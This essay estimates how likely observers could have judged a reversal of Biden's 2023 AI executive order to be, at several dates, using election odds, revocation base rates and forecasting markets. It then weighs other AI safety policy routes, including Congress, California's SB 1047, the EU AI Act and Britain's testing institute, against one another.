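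P(reversal) = P(R) × P(reversal | R) + P(D) × P(reversal | D)

R stands for a Republican win, D for a Democratic win, and the vertical bar means "given". No other party had a realistic chance, so P(D) is 1 − P(R). Reversal here means the order loses its legal force or its substance before November 2028. The forecasting site Metaculus later used the same deadline for a question about the order, which makes its forecast easier to compare with this estimate.

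Suppose the election is a coin toss, a Republican win dooms the order 90 per cent of the time, and a Democratic win dooms it 5 per cent of the time. Then the chance of reversal is

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.475

or 47.5 per cent. A more hopeful strategist might have put a Republican win at 40 per cent and reversal after it at 70 per cent, which gives 31 per cent. A gloomier one might have said 55, 95 and 10 per cent, which gives about 57. None of these is close to certainty, and before the election none could be. With even odds on the election and no danger at all from a Democrat, a Republican who was sure to revoke the order would still bring the total only to 50 per cent.

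These inputs fit the evidence better at some dates than at others. The 90 per cent figure is about right for January 2024 but too high for the day of the signing.

### The election odds

Republicans had not yet picked a candidate when Biden signed the order, but Trump was far ahead. On PredictIt, an American betting market, a winning share pays one dollar, so prices are rough probabilities. A share in Trump's nomination cost \$0.72 on 7 November 2023, compared with \$0.16 for Nikki Haley and \$0.11 for Ron DeSantis, according to Ballotpedia's *Joe Biden, Donald Trump lead respective presidential primary polling averages* (2023).

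Later that month, the financial news site Benzinga reported that the bookmaker Bet365 had Trump at −500 for the nomination. A bettor had to stake \$500 to win \$100, which implies a chance of 83 per cent. But the chances implied by a bookmaker's odds always add up to more than 100 per cent, because that is how bookmakers make money. Scaling the chances of the four Republicans listed to total 100 per cent lowers Trump's to about 76 per cent. PredictIt's prices and Bet365's odds therefore both implied roughly three chances in four.

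The general election was much closer. *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected the odds at the end of January 2024. Metaculus and PredictIt had the race at 50–50, and the election forecaster Nate Silver thought a Trump–Biden rematch would be roughly even. The commentator Matt Yglesias gave Trump 60 per cent. Manifold, which uses play money, favoured Biden, while Polymarket, which uses real money, favoured Trump. The post attributes this disagreement to who uses each site. It also discusses a ranking of election forecasters in which the two real-money markets did badly and Metaculus did well, which is a reason to give more weight to the 50 per cent estimate.

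The estimate of even odds for 30 October 2023 is inferred from these slightly later figures. This seems fair, because Biden's popularity had been falling since the start of the year while Trump's had been rising. A strategist might have given the Republicans 40 per cent if they expected Biden to regain the usual advantage of a sitting President, or 55 per cent if they trusted the polls.

The race still looked close after a year of campaigning. Two days before the vote, Ma (2024), in *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch*, reported that the exchange Kalshi had Trump at 51 per cent and Kamala Harris at 49. On PredictIt, a Harris contract cost 54 cents and a Trump contract 51, which gives Trump just under 49 per cent when the prices are scaled to add up to 100. The previous Tuesday he had been at about 57 per cent on the same scaling. These prices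 are evidence against the view that Trump's return was obvious in 2023, because people with money at stake still rated the race about even in November 2024.

### How often new Presidents revoke old orders

The *base rate* of reversal, meaning how often it has happened in comparable past cases, is low across all executive orders. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) analysed every order that Presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The data supported her theory that an order's survival depends partly on its own features and partly on the later political climate.

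*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on her study, reports that presidents eventually revoked 31 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, but that the average risk of revocation in any one year was only about 1.1 per cent. At that rate, an order would have about a 4 per cent chance of being revoked over a four-year term.

That 4 per cent would have been a poor forecast for the AI order, because the average includes many routine orders and years when the President who signed them was still in office. The better comparison is with what new Presidents do when they take over from the other party. Woolley and Peters (2021), in *Biden in Action*, counted the earlier orders that each of the last four Presidents had revoked by late April of his first year. *Between Two Fires* has first-year figures for three of those Presidents, covering only the immediate predecessor's orders.

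| New President | Earlier orders revoked by late April | Predecessor's orders revoked in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 5 | 25 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 | 9 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 13 | 11 |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 67 | no figure |

Trump's 13 include one of his own, the first version of his travel ban, which he revoked when he issued a second.

Obama signed 276 executive orders over his two terms and Trump signed 220 in his first, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year* (2025). Trump's revocations in 2017 therefore covered about 4 per cent of Obama's orders, and Biden's in 2021 covered up to 30 per cent of Trump's. The second figure is an upper limit because some of the 67 orders Biden revoked may have come from earlier Presidents. A strategist in October 2023 had to guess whether Biden had set a new pattern or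 had reacted to one unusual predecessor.

Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* reports that Trump revoked 91 of Biden's orders in January and February 2025, a pace it describes as unprecedented in modern times. That was 56 per cent of the 162 orders Biden had signed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump had reversed 62 per cent after a year. A critic who says that Presidents simply revoke each other's orders is probably relying on these figures, which nobody had in 2023. None of the four Presidents in the table had come close to such a rate in his first hundred days.

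The AI order was at greater risk of reversal than an average order. *Between Two Fires* reports that prominent and complicated orders are more likely to change, and that Presidents are most likely to revoke orders far from their own views. Biden's order was front-page news and exceptionally long. Orders based on a statute passed within the preceding year last longer, but Biden's invoked the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950. One feature in its favour was that Biden signed it while Republicans held the House of Representatives. Thrower had found that orders from periods of divided government last longer, perhaps because Presidents write less provocative ones.

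Control of Congress matters as well. In *Between Two Fires*, the odds of a revocation are 86 per cent lower when the President's opponents control Congress. Applied literally, this would reduce a 90 per cent chance of revocation (odds of 9 to 1) to 56 per cent (odds of 1.26 to 1). A strategist would have been wrong to apply it literally, because the finding comes from ordinary orders, most of which no candidate had promised to cancel. Still, it was a reason not to treat revocation under a Republican as certain, since nobody knew in 2023 which party would hold Congress.

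Precedent in AI policy also suggested that Biden's executive order would survive a change of president. Trump had signed executive orders on AI in his first term, and Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) notes that Biden left them in place.

### From the signing to the party platform

The order's first critics objected to it but did not talk about repeal. The Washington Times (2023) gathered some of their reactions on the day the order was issued. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained of red tape that could help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that Biden was turning voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, granted that many of the order's goals were laudable but compared it with Obamacare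 and warned of a new government agency. A Republican President could have addressed most of these complaints by amending the order.

On this evidence, about 70 per cent seems a fair guess at the chance that Trump would reverse the order if he won. For another Republican, with less of a personal quarrel with Biden, 55 per cent is perhaps reasonable. With Trump at three chances in four for the nomination, and assuming that the other candidates were about as electable as he was, the average is

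0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.66

The 66 per cent estimate is far above the base rate. The order's prominence and its distance from Republican views would have to multiply the odds by about four and a half to raise Biden's 30 per cent to 66. A more cautious strategist who only doubled the odds would have said 46 per cent. We can't use data to settle which estimate was right, because no President before Biden had signed an order like this one.

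Trump removed much of the doubt on 2 December 2023, thirty-three days after the signing. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he said, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order", and promised to do it on his first day. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* gives free speech as his reason. Trump claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had used AI to censor political speech, and he also promised to ban such censorship.

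Trump needed only his signature to keep the promise he made in Cedar Rapids. Campaign promises often deserve more doubt than this one because a President usually needs Congress to keep them. Reversal also needed very little work from his staff. As *Between Two Fires* points out, rewriting a long order requires agencies to negotiate over new text, while revoking it is a yes-or-no decision. After Cedar Rapids, a strategist could reasonably have raised her estimate of the chance of reversal under Trump from 70 to about 93 per cent. By the end of January he had also won the Iowa caucuses and the New Hampshire primary, so few people still expected a different nominee. Together, the promise and his likely nomination bring the chance of reversal after a Republican win to about 90 per cent.

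Seven months after the rally, the Republican Party adopted his position in its platform of 8 July 2024, which promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The platform also said the order imposed "radical leftwing ideas" on the technology, according to Route Fifty. On 31 July Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to rescind the order through an amendment to an AI bill in the committee. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that the committee blocked the amendment by 14 votes to 12, along party lines.

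The platform and the vote added little to what people already knew about Trump, but more to what they knew about other Republicans. In October 2023 a conservative think tank praised the order's goals, and nine months later the Republicans on the committee voted as a bloc to get rid of it. If something had stopped Trump from running, his replacement would probably have felt obliged to revoke it too. That justifies raising the probability of revocation under a Republican President slightly, to 95 per cent.

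### The estimate at four dates

| Date | Republican win | Reversal given a Republican win | Reversal given a Democratic win | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 (signing) | 50% | 66% | 5% | 36% |
| 29 January 2024 | 50% | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 3 November 2024 | 51% | 95% | 5% | 51% |
| 6 November 2024 (day after the election) | 100% | 95% | – | 95% |

The estimated chance of reversal rose by about twelve points between the signing and the end of January. Roughly nine came from the Cedar Rapids pledge and three from Trump's growing hold on the nomination. The platform and the committee vote added only two or three points over the following summer. The election then added 44 points overnight. The remaining 5 per cent on 6 November allows for the possibility that Trump would be distracted from revoking the order, or would replace it with a similar one.

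The October figure is the least certain of the four because it depends most on judgment. A strategist who said 46 per cent instead of 66 would have got a total of about 26 per cent. One who assumed from the start that any Republican would almost certainly revoke the order would have got 47.5 per cent on the day of the signing. Any total between those two seems defensible given what people knew then.

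The 5 per cent for a Democratic President mainly reflects the risk that the courts would reject part of the order. A Democrat could also easily have replaced the order with a newer one, as Trump replaced his own travel ban, but that would count as a reversal only if the new order dropped the substance. Late in 2024, Manifold's market on whether judges would reject the rule on reporting large computing clusters, *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2*, stood at 11 per cent. Only seven people had traded on it, so the figure is nearly useless as a forecast. Doubling the 5 per cent to 10 would add only two and a half points to the total.

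The chance of reversal depends most on the election odds. With the January inputs, raising the probability of a Republican win by ten percentage points raises the chance of reversal by 8.5 points, while raising the probability that a Republican president would reverse the order by ten points raises it by 5. In early 2024, a strategist would therefore have learned more about the order's future from the presidential race than from Republicans' statements about AI.

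If hindsight bias were as large as Fischhoff measured, someone who put the chance of reversal at 36 per cent in October 2023 would later remember having said 53 per cent. Someone who sincerely recalls thinking that the order would "probably" be reversed may therefore have put the chance below 50 per cent at the time.

A funder who made a grant in June 2023, before there was an order, could only have asked how well executive action in general survives a change of party, and would have put the chance of reversal well below 47.5 per cent. Anyone who spent 2024 building a programme on the order's reporting rules faced about an even chance of losing it, as Trump had by then announced on stage that he would revoke the order.

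### Forecasts people made at the time

On 19 January 2024, Metaculus asked its users whether the executive order would be "revoked or materially amended before November 2028" (*Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, 2024). Thirty-one people made forecasts. The last forecast value was 88.5 per cent, and Metaculus closed the question as a Yes on the day Trump revoked the order.

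That number is the question's final value, from after the election, so it doesn't show that forecasters saw the reversal coming. If anything, it looks low for January 2025, perhaps because some of the 31 forecasters never updated their forecasts. The relevant forecast here is the one from January 2024. Metaculus set 22 January 2024, three days after the question opened, as the time for scoring early forecasts, but its page gives only the last value, and no other source found so far gives the early ones.

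Even an early value would need adjusting, because the Metaculus question counts material amendments as well as reversal, and Presidents amend orders often. According to *Between Two Fires*, they amended 21 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and longer and more prominent orders were more likely to change. AI was also developing so fast that a friendly President might well have wanted to update the order within five years. If a Democrat had a 30 per cent chance of materially amending or revoking it, and a Republican 92 per cent, then at even election odds the probability of a Yes in January 2024 was 61 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for a reversal. An early community forecast of 60 per cent would therefore have agreed with the estimate in the table, although it would look much more pessimistic at first.

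Other forecasts are less useful. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) was a real-money market with a clear deadline that a funder could have used, but it opened on 9 November 2024, four days after the election.

After the vote, public predictions quickly became almost unanimous. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* lists about a dozen. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicted on 8 November that there would "likely be a day one repeal". The law firm Mintz predicted on 14 November that Trump would repeal most if not all of the order, possibly on his first day. A few people expected him to roll back only some of it. At least some of the dates on the list can't be when the predictions were first made, because it dates one law firm's prediction that Trump would revoke the order "by February" to 14 February 2025, more than three weeks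 after he had done so.

Even with that caution, the pattern fits the jump in the table. People who said in November 2024 that the order would be reversed were right, but they knew the election result, which strategists had not known a week earlier.

### The order and the wider turn

Revoking Biden's order would not necessarily have meant turning against AI safety policy in general. Trump could have revoked it on his first day and then signed a shorter one that kept the tests for weapons risks and dropped the rest. His stated reasons left room for that. In Cedar Rapids he objected to censorship, and the objections in the Republican platform were to lost innovation and left-wing ideas. Someone could oppose censorship and left-wing ideas and still want to know whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

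Mintz's *AI Under a Second Trump Administration* (2024), which the firm published nine days after the election, did conclude from Trump's campaign statements and first term that he would probably deregulate. But it also says that, apart from the pledge to repeal the order, he had released no specific details of his AI policy. Strategists in 2023 had even less evidence of what he would do.

One Metaculus question, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, falls between the two events. It concerned whether companies would still have to report on their models at the end of 2025 if Trump won. In a copy of the page from 27 January 2025, 34 forecasters put the chance at 29 per cent, implying a 71 per cent chance that the rules would be gone. That is lower than the 90 per cent or more for reversal of the order itself, presumably because Congress or the Commerce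 Department might have kept some reporting requirements by other means.

It isn't clear when the forecasters arrived at that number. If they already held roughly this view before the election, then at even odds, and with the same 5 per cent for a Democratic President, the chance of losing the reporting rules was

0.50 × 0.71 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.38

or 38 per cent. For anyone who cared mainly about catastrophic risk, this is arguably a more important number than the 47.5 per cent for the order.

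A general turn against safety policy must have been less likely than the loss of Biden's order, at least under Trump, since he would be very unlikely to make such a turn and keep the order. If a strategist in January 2024 gave Trump an even chance of winning and thought a victory had an even chance of bringing such a turn, she would have put the turn's overall chance at about 25 per cent. The second figure is only a guess, and "a general turn" is too vague to score. But unless she was nearly certain that Trump would turn against safety policy generally, the wider turn would have looked a good deal less likely than the loss of the order. Critics who treat the two as one prediction are giving themselves credit for a much harder forecast.

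Even in the week Trump revoked Biden's AI order, well-placed people did not know what would follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some of Trump's keenest supporters in the technology industry were unsure. Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale, called Biden's order too long but would not name anything harmful in it. The law firm Wiley's note *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) treats the revocation as expected and what would happen to projects agencies had begun under the order as the open question. When Trump signed his own AI order on 23 January, Eric Gastfriend of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, according to Fortune (2025). The next day, Michigan Public's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025) reported that Trump wanted to keep one of Biden's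 AI measures.

The AI Safety Institute caused the same confusion on a smaller scale. After the revocation, Robert Cousineau, a user of the online forum LessWrong, bet that the institute would soon close because he believed Biden's order had created it. He sold his shares at a modest profit when he learned that the institute depended on the order less directly than he had thought, and he half expected Trump to reorganise it instead. That guess was closer, since the Commerce Department kept the institute open and renamed it later in 2025.

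## Policy routes that did not depend on the White House

An even chance of losing Executive Order 14110 was a serious risk unless strategists had also made gains elsewhere. In 2023 they had at least four other routes: a statute from Congress, a law in California, the European Union's AI Act, and the British government's work on testing models. No American president could undo a win on any of these routes alone.

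### Congress

Akash Wasil was working at the Center for AI Safety when he went to Washington in May 2023. He emailed the technology staff of congressional offices and had 50 to 70 meetings by the end of June. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath posted on LessWrong late that year.

Most of the people Wasil met had no settled view, though he had half expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction. Many were eager for someone to explain what a large language model was. In about one office in ten, staff said their member might introduce an AI bill or help lead someone else's. They often asked for draft legislation, which he did not have and later thought he should have brought. By his count, about four of the people he met both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along, three working for Democrats and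 one for a Republican.

These are one person's impressions, and Wasil warned that congressional staff are supposed to be nice to visitors. A more sceptical commenter, who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018, wrote that the offices that are easiest to meet tend to have the least power. He added that Wasil's account had left out the committees, whose chairs largely decide which bills advance.

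Still, the meetings are decent evidence of a *policy window*, a limited period in which attention and politics make new policy unusually easy to pass. After them, Wasil also thought it would be very hard to get Congress to act. Few bills pass in any year, and with a Democratic Senate and a Republican House, an AI bill needed support from both parties.

Before the trip he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent person told him not to go. According to a reply under Akash and hath's dialogue, people who did talk to policymakers focused on the executive branch because it acts faster, though a new agency or a licensing system would probably need Congress.

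The crowd's final forecast on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* gave a 1 per cent chance of a federal law with binding requirements for AI before 1 January 2026. Executive orders, research funding and study committees did not count. A final forecast like this mostly reflects how little time was left, so it does not show what people expected in 2023.

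A strategist in mid-2023 would have had to start from the fact that only one or two in every hundred bills introduced in Congress become law. That figure understates the chances of a popular idea, because several members may introduce versions of it and leaders can attach it to a larger bill. Given this much interest from both parties, 5 per cent seems a reasonable guess for the chance of a binding law on advanced models by the end of 2024. Someone impressed by Wasil's meetings might have put the chance at 15 per cent.

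Congress discussed AI at length, but by the end of 2024 it had passed no law of the kind the strategists wanted. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held nine private forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that left the bills to the committees. On 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee blocked Ted Cruz's attempt to rescind Biden's order and approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a statutory basis, but the full Senate never voted on the bill.

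### California and SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than \$100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn their models off.

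The strategists were more directly behind SB 1047 than behind the executive order. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Action Fund is the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement, and Encode Justice had co-written the October 2023 licensing letter.

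Wiener narrowed the bill in August after companies objected, dropping a proposed state regulator and limiting when the attorney general could sue. Anthropic then judged it good on balance. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley stayed opposed (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The legislature passed it at the end of the month by large margins, which left the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat.

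Participants in the online thread *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* discussed why forecasters thought a veto was so much more likely than the base rate of 15 per cent. One explanation was that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed the bill. One participant believed that she had never before opposed a state bill by a California Democrat. Another explanation was that Newsom wanted to be President and cared about national opinion.

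Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier* (2024) opened on 6 August and drew 118 forecasters. The page gives only their final value of 1 per cent for enactment, but it also reports a score from which one can recover roughly what they thought earlier. Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast as

score = 100 × log₂(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability given to what really happened, and it averages the result over the life of the question. The crowd scored 19.9. A single unchanging forecast would earn that with p = 0.574, or a 43 per cent chance of enactment. Since the crowd ended near 1 per cent, it must have been above 43 for part of the time.

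By 20 September forecasters had come to expect a veto. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77 per cent chance of a veto, 17 per cent of a signature and 6 per cent of the bill becoming law without one, for a 23 per cent chance of enactment. A linked copy of the Metaculus question also showed 23 per cent. The politics of this particular bill had raised the odds of a veto to about 19 times those implied by the 15 per cent base rate. Newsom had said on 17 September that he was undecided, according to Emerald's *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024).

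Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to regulating models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe at all that Newsom found the bill too narrow, and attributed the veto to lobbying and political calculation. Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that year, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

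The California legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

If Newsom had signed the bill, a new President could not have revoked it. Repeal would have required votes in both houses of the California legislature, where Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats, and a governor's signature. The main danger was that Congress could override it with a federal law. If Pelosi's opposition and Newsom's ambitions affected the result, the state route was also not fully separate from national politics.

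### Brussels

The EU's rules for general-purpose models were added late and almost removed. The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and left most others alone. A model that could be put to almost any use had no obvious place in this scheme. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied from 2021 to have such systems covered.

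National ministers, who share lawmaking with the European Parliament, agreed in December 2022 that some of the high-risk duties should extend to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted to place duties directly on the makers of foundation models.

At that point both sides of the negotiation had a text on the subject, so a strategist could reasonably have put the chance of binding rules at perhaps 60 per cent. That estimate would have looked too high in November, when France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest countries, proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American companies.

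On 8 December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by adversarial methods, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, written with the companies and outside experts, would explain how to meet these duties.

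The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. By the end of that year it had changed little in practice, because the duties on general-purpose models would not start until August 2025 and the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026. The code had reached only its second draft.

Repealing the Act would require a proposal from the Commission and approval from the Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Weakening it is easier, because the Commission can adjust the computing threshold unless the Parliament or the governments object. The Act's effect also depends heavily on how strictly officials read the code.

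### London

Britain's AI Safety Institute had little more legal protection than its American counterpart. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on AI models in 2023 with £100 million, and turned it into the institute that November. The institute was part of a government department and was not established by an Act of Parliament, so a minister could have closed it.

A change of government was also much more likely than in America, since Labour had led the polls by a wide margin for most of 2023. Yet the danger was small, because Labour did not dislike the institute. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who spoke for the party on technology, said that a Labour government would make companies share their test results by law, where Sunak had relied on promises. The method used for Executive Order 14110 gives a very different answer here. With a 90 per cent chance of a change of government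 and, generously, a 10 per cent chance that the new one would shut or gut the institute,

0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

or 9 per cent.

Labour won the election of 4 July 2024 by a large majority. It kept the institute but in August shelved £1.3 billion that Sunak had planned to spend on computing for science and AI. In November the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model, and Kyle, by then the responsible minister, promised legislation to make the British institute independent. He had not introduced a bill by the end of the year.

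So an institution with a weak legal basis survived a change of government because both parties wanted it. The American institute had a similar form and function, but by the summer of 2024 one of the two parties had promised to repeal the order that gave it much of its work.

### How long laws last

Congress seldom repeals important laws. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major statutory repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of about 1.3 per two-year Congress. This count doesn't show what share of major laws were repealed. Even so, the contrast with executive orders is clear, since Presidents eventually revoked nearly a third of them.

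The two political scientists studied when repeals happen using a survival model, the kind doctors use to study how long patients live after a treatment. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) summarises their finding that repeal is most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority, and that the two conditions reinforce each other. One standard deviation more unity roughly tripled the modelled probability of a repeal for the Republicans who took Congress in 1995 after decades out of power, but more unity made no difference for a party that had held both chambers for the previous ten years.

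Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* compares bills introduced over sixty years. Bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. Ragusa argues that a repeal leaves little to bargain over, while sponsors of a new law can trade favours until they have a majority. The people who benefit from an existing law also organise to defend it. The risk of repeal is greatest in a law's first ten years and falls sharply afterwards.

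An AI safety statute would probably have been easier to repeal than these averages imply. Chip factory subsidies have defenders because the money goes to particular companies in particular districts. Safety reporting, by contrast, imposes costs on a few companies and spreads its benefit across everybody, so few people would have lost their income if Congress had dropped it.

Congress sometimes repeals a law soon after passing it. It passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, an expansion of health insurance for older people, in 1988 and repealed it the next year. Econlib's *The 1989 repeal of an entitlement* presents this case as an exception to Ragusa's conditions. Congress can also withhold a law's funding or amend it substantially. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) argues that how long a law stays unchanged depends partly on the politics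 of its passage, such as whether the two parties shared power.

Policies set through weak instruments sometimes last, too. Under President Obama, the Justice Department issued memos that left cannabis businesses alone in states that had legalised them. Trump's first Attorney General withdrew the memos in January 2018, but two years later federal enforcement had not visibly resumed.

None of this shows whether winning makes a difference in the long run, because a policy that lasts might have been adopted anyway. Close referendums in American states are closer to an experiment. When a measure passes or fails by less than 2.5 percentage points, luck plays a large part in the result, so narrow winners and narrow losers should otherwise be similar. Across more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40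 or even 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers.

The most likely explanation is that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies that later attracted more interest were less likely to last, which is a bad sign for AI policy, since interest in AI was clearly going to grow after 2023. A narrow defeat is also less final than it seems, because many policies that narrowly failed eventually passed. In Congress, failed policies often came back in a weaker form, and in 2025 California enacted a milder law on the same subject as SB 1047.

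A funder deciding in June 2023 could have read the work on repeals. The referendum figures did not come out until that autumn, so they should not count against her.

### Durable gains are harder to win

A federal statute is hard both to pass and to repeal, because each requires two chambers and a President. A strategist therefore had to multiply the chance of winning a policy by the chance that it would last. The table does this using what was known in late July 2023, when the White House had announced that an executive order was coming. The order's 64 per cent chance of survival comes from an October estimate that it had a 36 per cent chance of being reversed. The other inputs are rough guesses.

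| Route | Chance of a win | Chance that a win lasts until November 2028 | Chance of a lasting win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order with reporting duties | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| Binding federal statute | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| California statute | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| British testing institute | 80% | 90% | 72% |

On these numbers, a federal statute would have had to be worth about eleven times as much as the order to be the better target. With a 15 per cent chance of passing, it would still have had to be worth nearly four times as much. That is conceivable, since a statute could have created a licensing system, which the order did not. But the criticism that they should have got a law is weak unless the critic says how likely a law was.

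Europe's rules are the exception to the trade-off. They were both durable and fairly likely to be adopted, because the EU had been working on the AI Act for two years before most strategists turned to policy. That head start also limits how much credit those strategists can take. The table gives the chance that each policy would exist, regardless of who brought it about.

Spreading effort across several policies also raised the chance that at least one would last. If the outcomes of the order, the California bill and the EU rules had been independent, that chance would have been about 81 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the order alone. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the same companies lobbied in all three places. Lasting EU rules also do not make up for losing the US order, though American companies must follow them to sell their models in the EU.

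### How concentrated the effort was

No available budget shows how much money went to each of these routes, and the best head count combines policy with other non-technical work. The remaining evidence is about who worked where.

The organisations named so far worked through a fairly wide range of institutions. The Future of Life Institute worked in Brussels as well as Washington. The Center for AI Safety let Wasil go to Congress, and its political arm sponsored the California bill. Open Philanthropy funded a Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship that placed people in congressional offices as well as federal agencies. Much of the field did not lobby at all. Wasil found that most people in AI governance wrote research papers, and several governments can use the same research. The idea of regulating models by the computing power used to train them was included in Biden's order, the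 California bill and the EU Act.

This refutes the claim that the whole strategy depended on one American election, but it does not show that the effort was well balanced. People who dealt with the federal government seem to have favoured the executive branch, and the results fit that impression. When Americans voted in November 2024, the EU had a law and Britain had an institute that both its main parties supported. In the United States, all the federal gains rested on executive decisions, and the main attempt at a state law on catastrophic risk had failed five weeks earlier.

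## Whether the policy work was worth doing at those odds

A strategist who gave Executive Order 14110 only an even chance of surviving could still have been right to work for it. People sensibly take bets at worse odds when the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. Given what people could know before the November 2024 election, the work was probably worth doing for someone who expected modest backlash and had no excellent alternative. It probably wasn't worth doing for someone who expected heavy backlash, or who could have done first-rate technical research instead.

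Five quantities go into that judgment:

- V is the value of the policy if it lasts.
- p is the chance of reversal.
- r is the *residual value*, the share of the policy's benefit that remains after a reversal, such as trained staff, tested methods or text that legislators copy into later laws.
- B is the *backlash cost*, the harm that the attempt itself does to later policy efforts, for instance by provoking organised opposition or giving the subject a partisan label.
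- A is the value of the best other use of the same effort, including technical safety research.

The policy lasts with probability 1 − p and is then worth V. After a reversal, only rV is left. The strategists pay the backlash cost either way, so the work is worth doing when

(1 − p)V + prV − B > A

The left side simplifies to V − pV(1 − r) − B, which is the policy's full value minus the expected loss from reversal and the backlash cost. Solving for p gives the *break-even probability*, the chance of reversal above which the policy work was worth less than the best other use of the same effort:

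break-even probability = (V − B − A) / (V(1 − r))

As an illustration, let V = 10, r = 0.3 and A = 4, in arbitrary units, since nobody has measured any of these. The break-even probability of reversal is then 5/7, or about 71 per cent, if B = 1, and 3/7, or about 43 per cent, if B = 3. At the January 2024 estimate of a 47.5 per cent chance of reversal, the policy work is worth 5.7 if B = 1 and 3.7 if B = 3, compared with 4 for the alternative. So two people could agree about the election, Trump's intentions and the order's quality, and still disagree about whether to work on it because they assign different values to B.

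### What moves the answer

On the day Biden signed the order, a careful person could have put the chance of reversal anywhere from 26 to 47.5 per cent. In the example, moving across that range changes the value of the work by 1.5 points. Raising the backlash cost from 1 to 3 changes it by 2 points. At a 47.5 per cent chance of reversal, raising the residual share from 0 to 0.6 changes it by almost 3 points. The table gives the break-even probability for several combinations, with V and A as before.

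| Residual share (r) | Break-even if B = 1 | Break-even if B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
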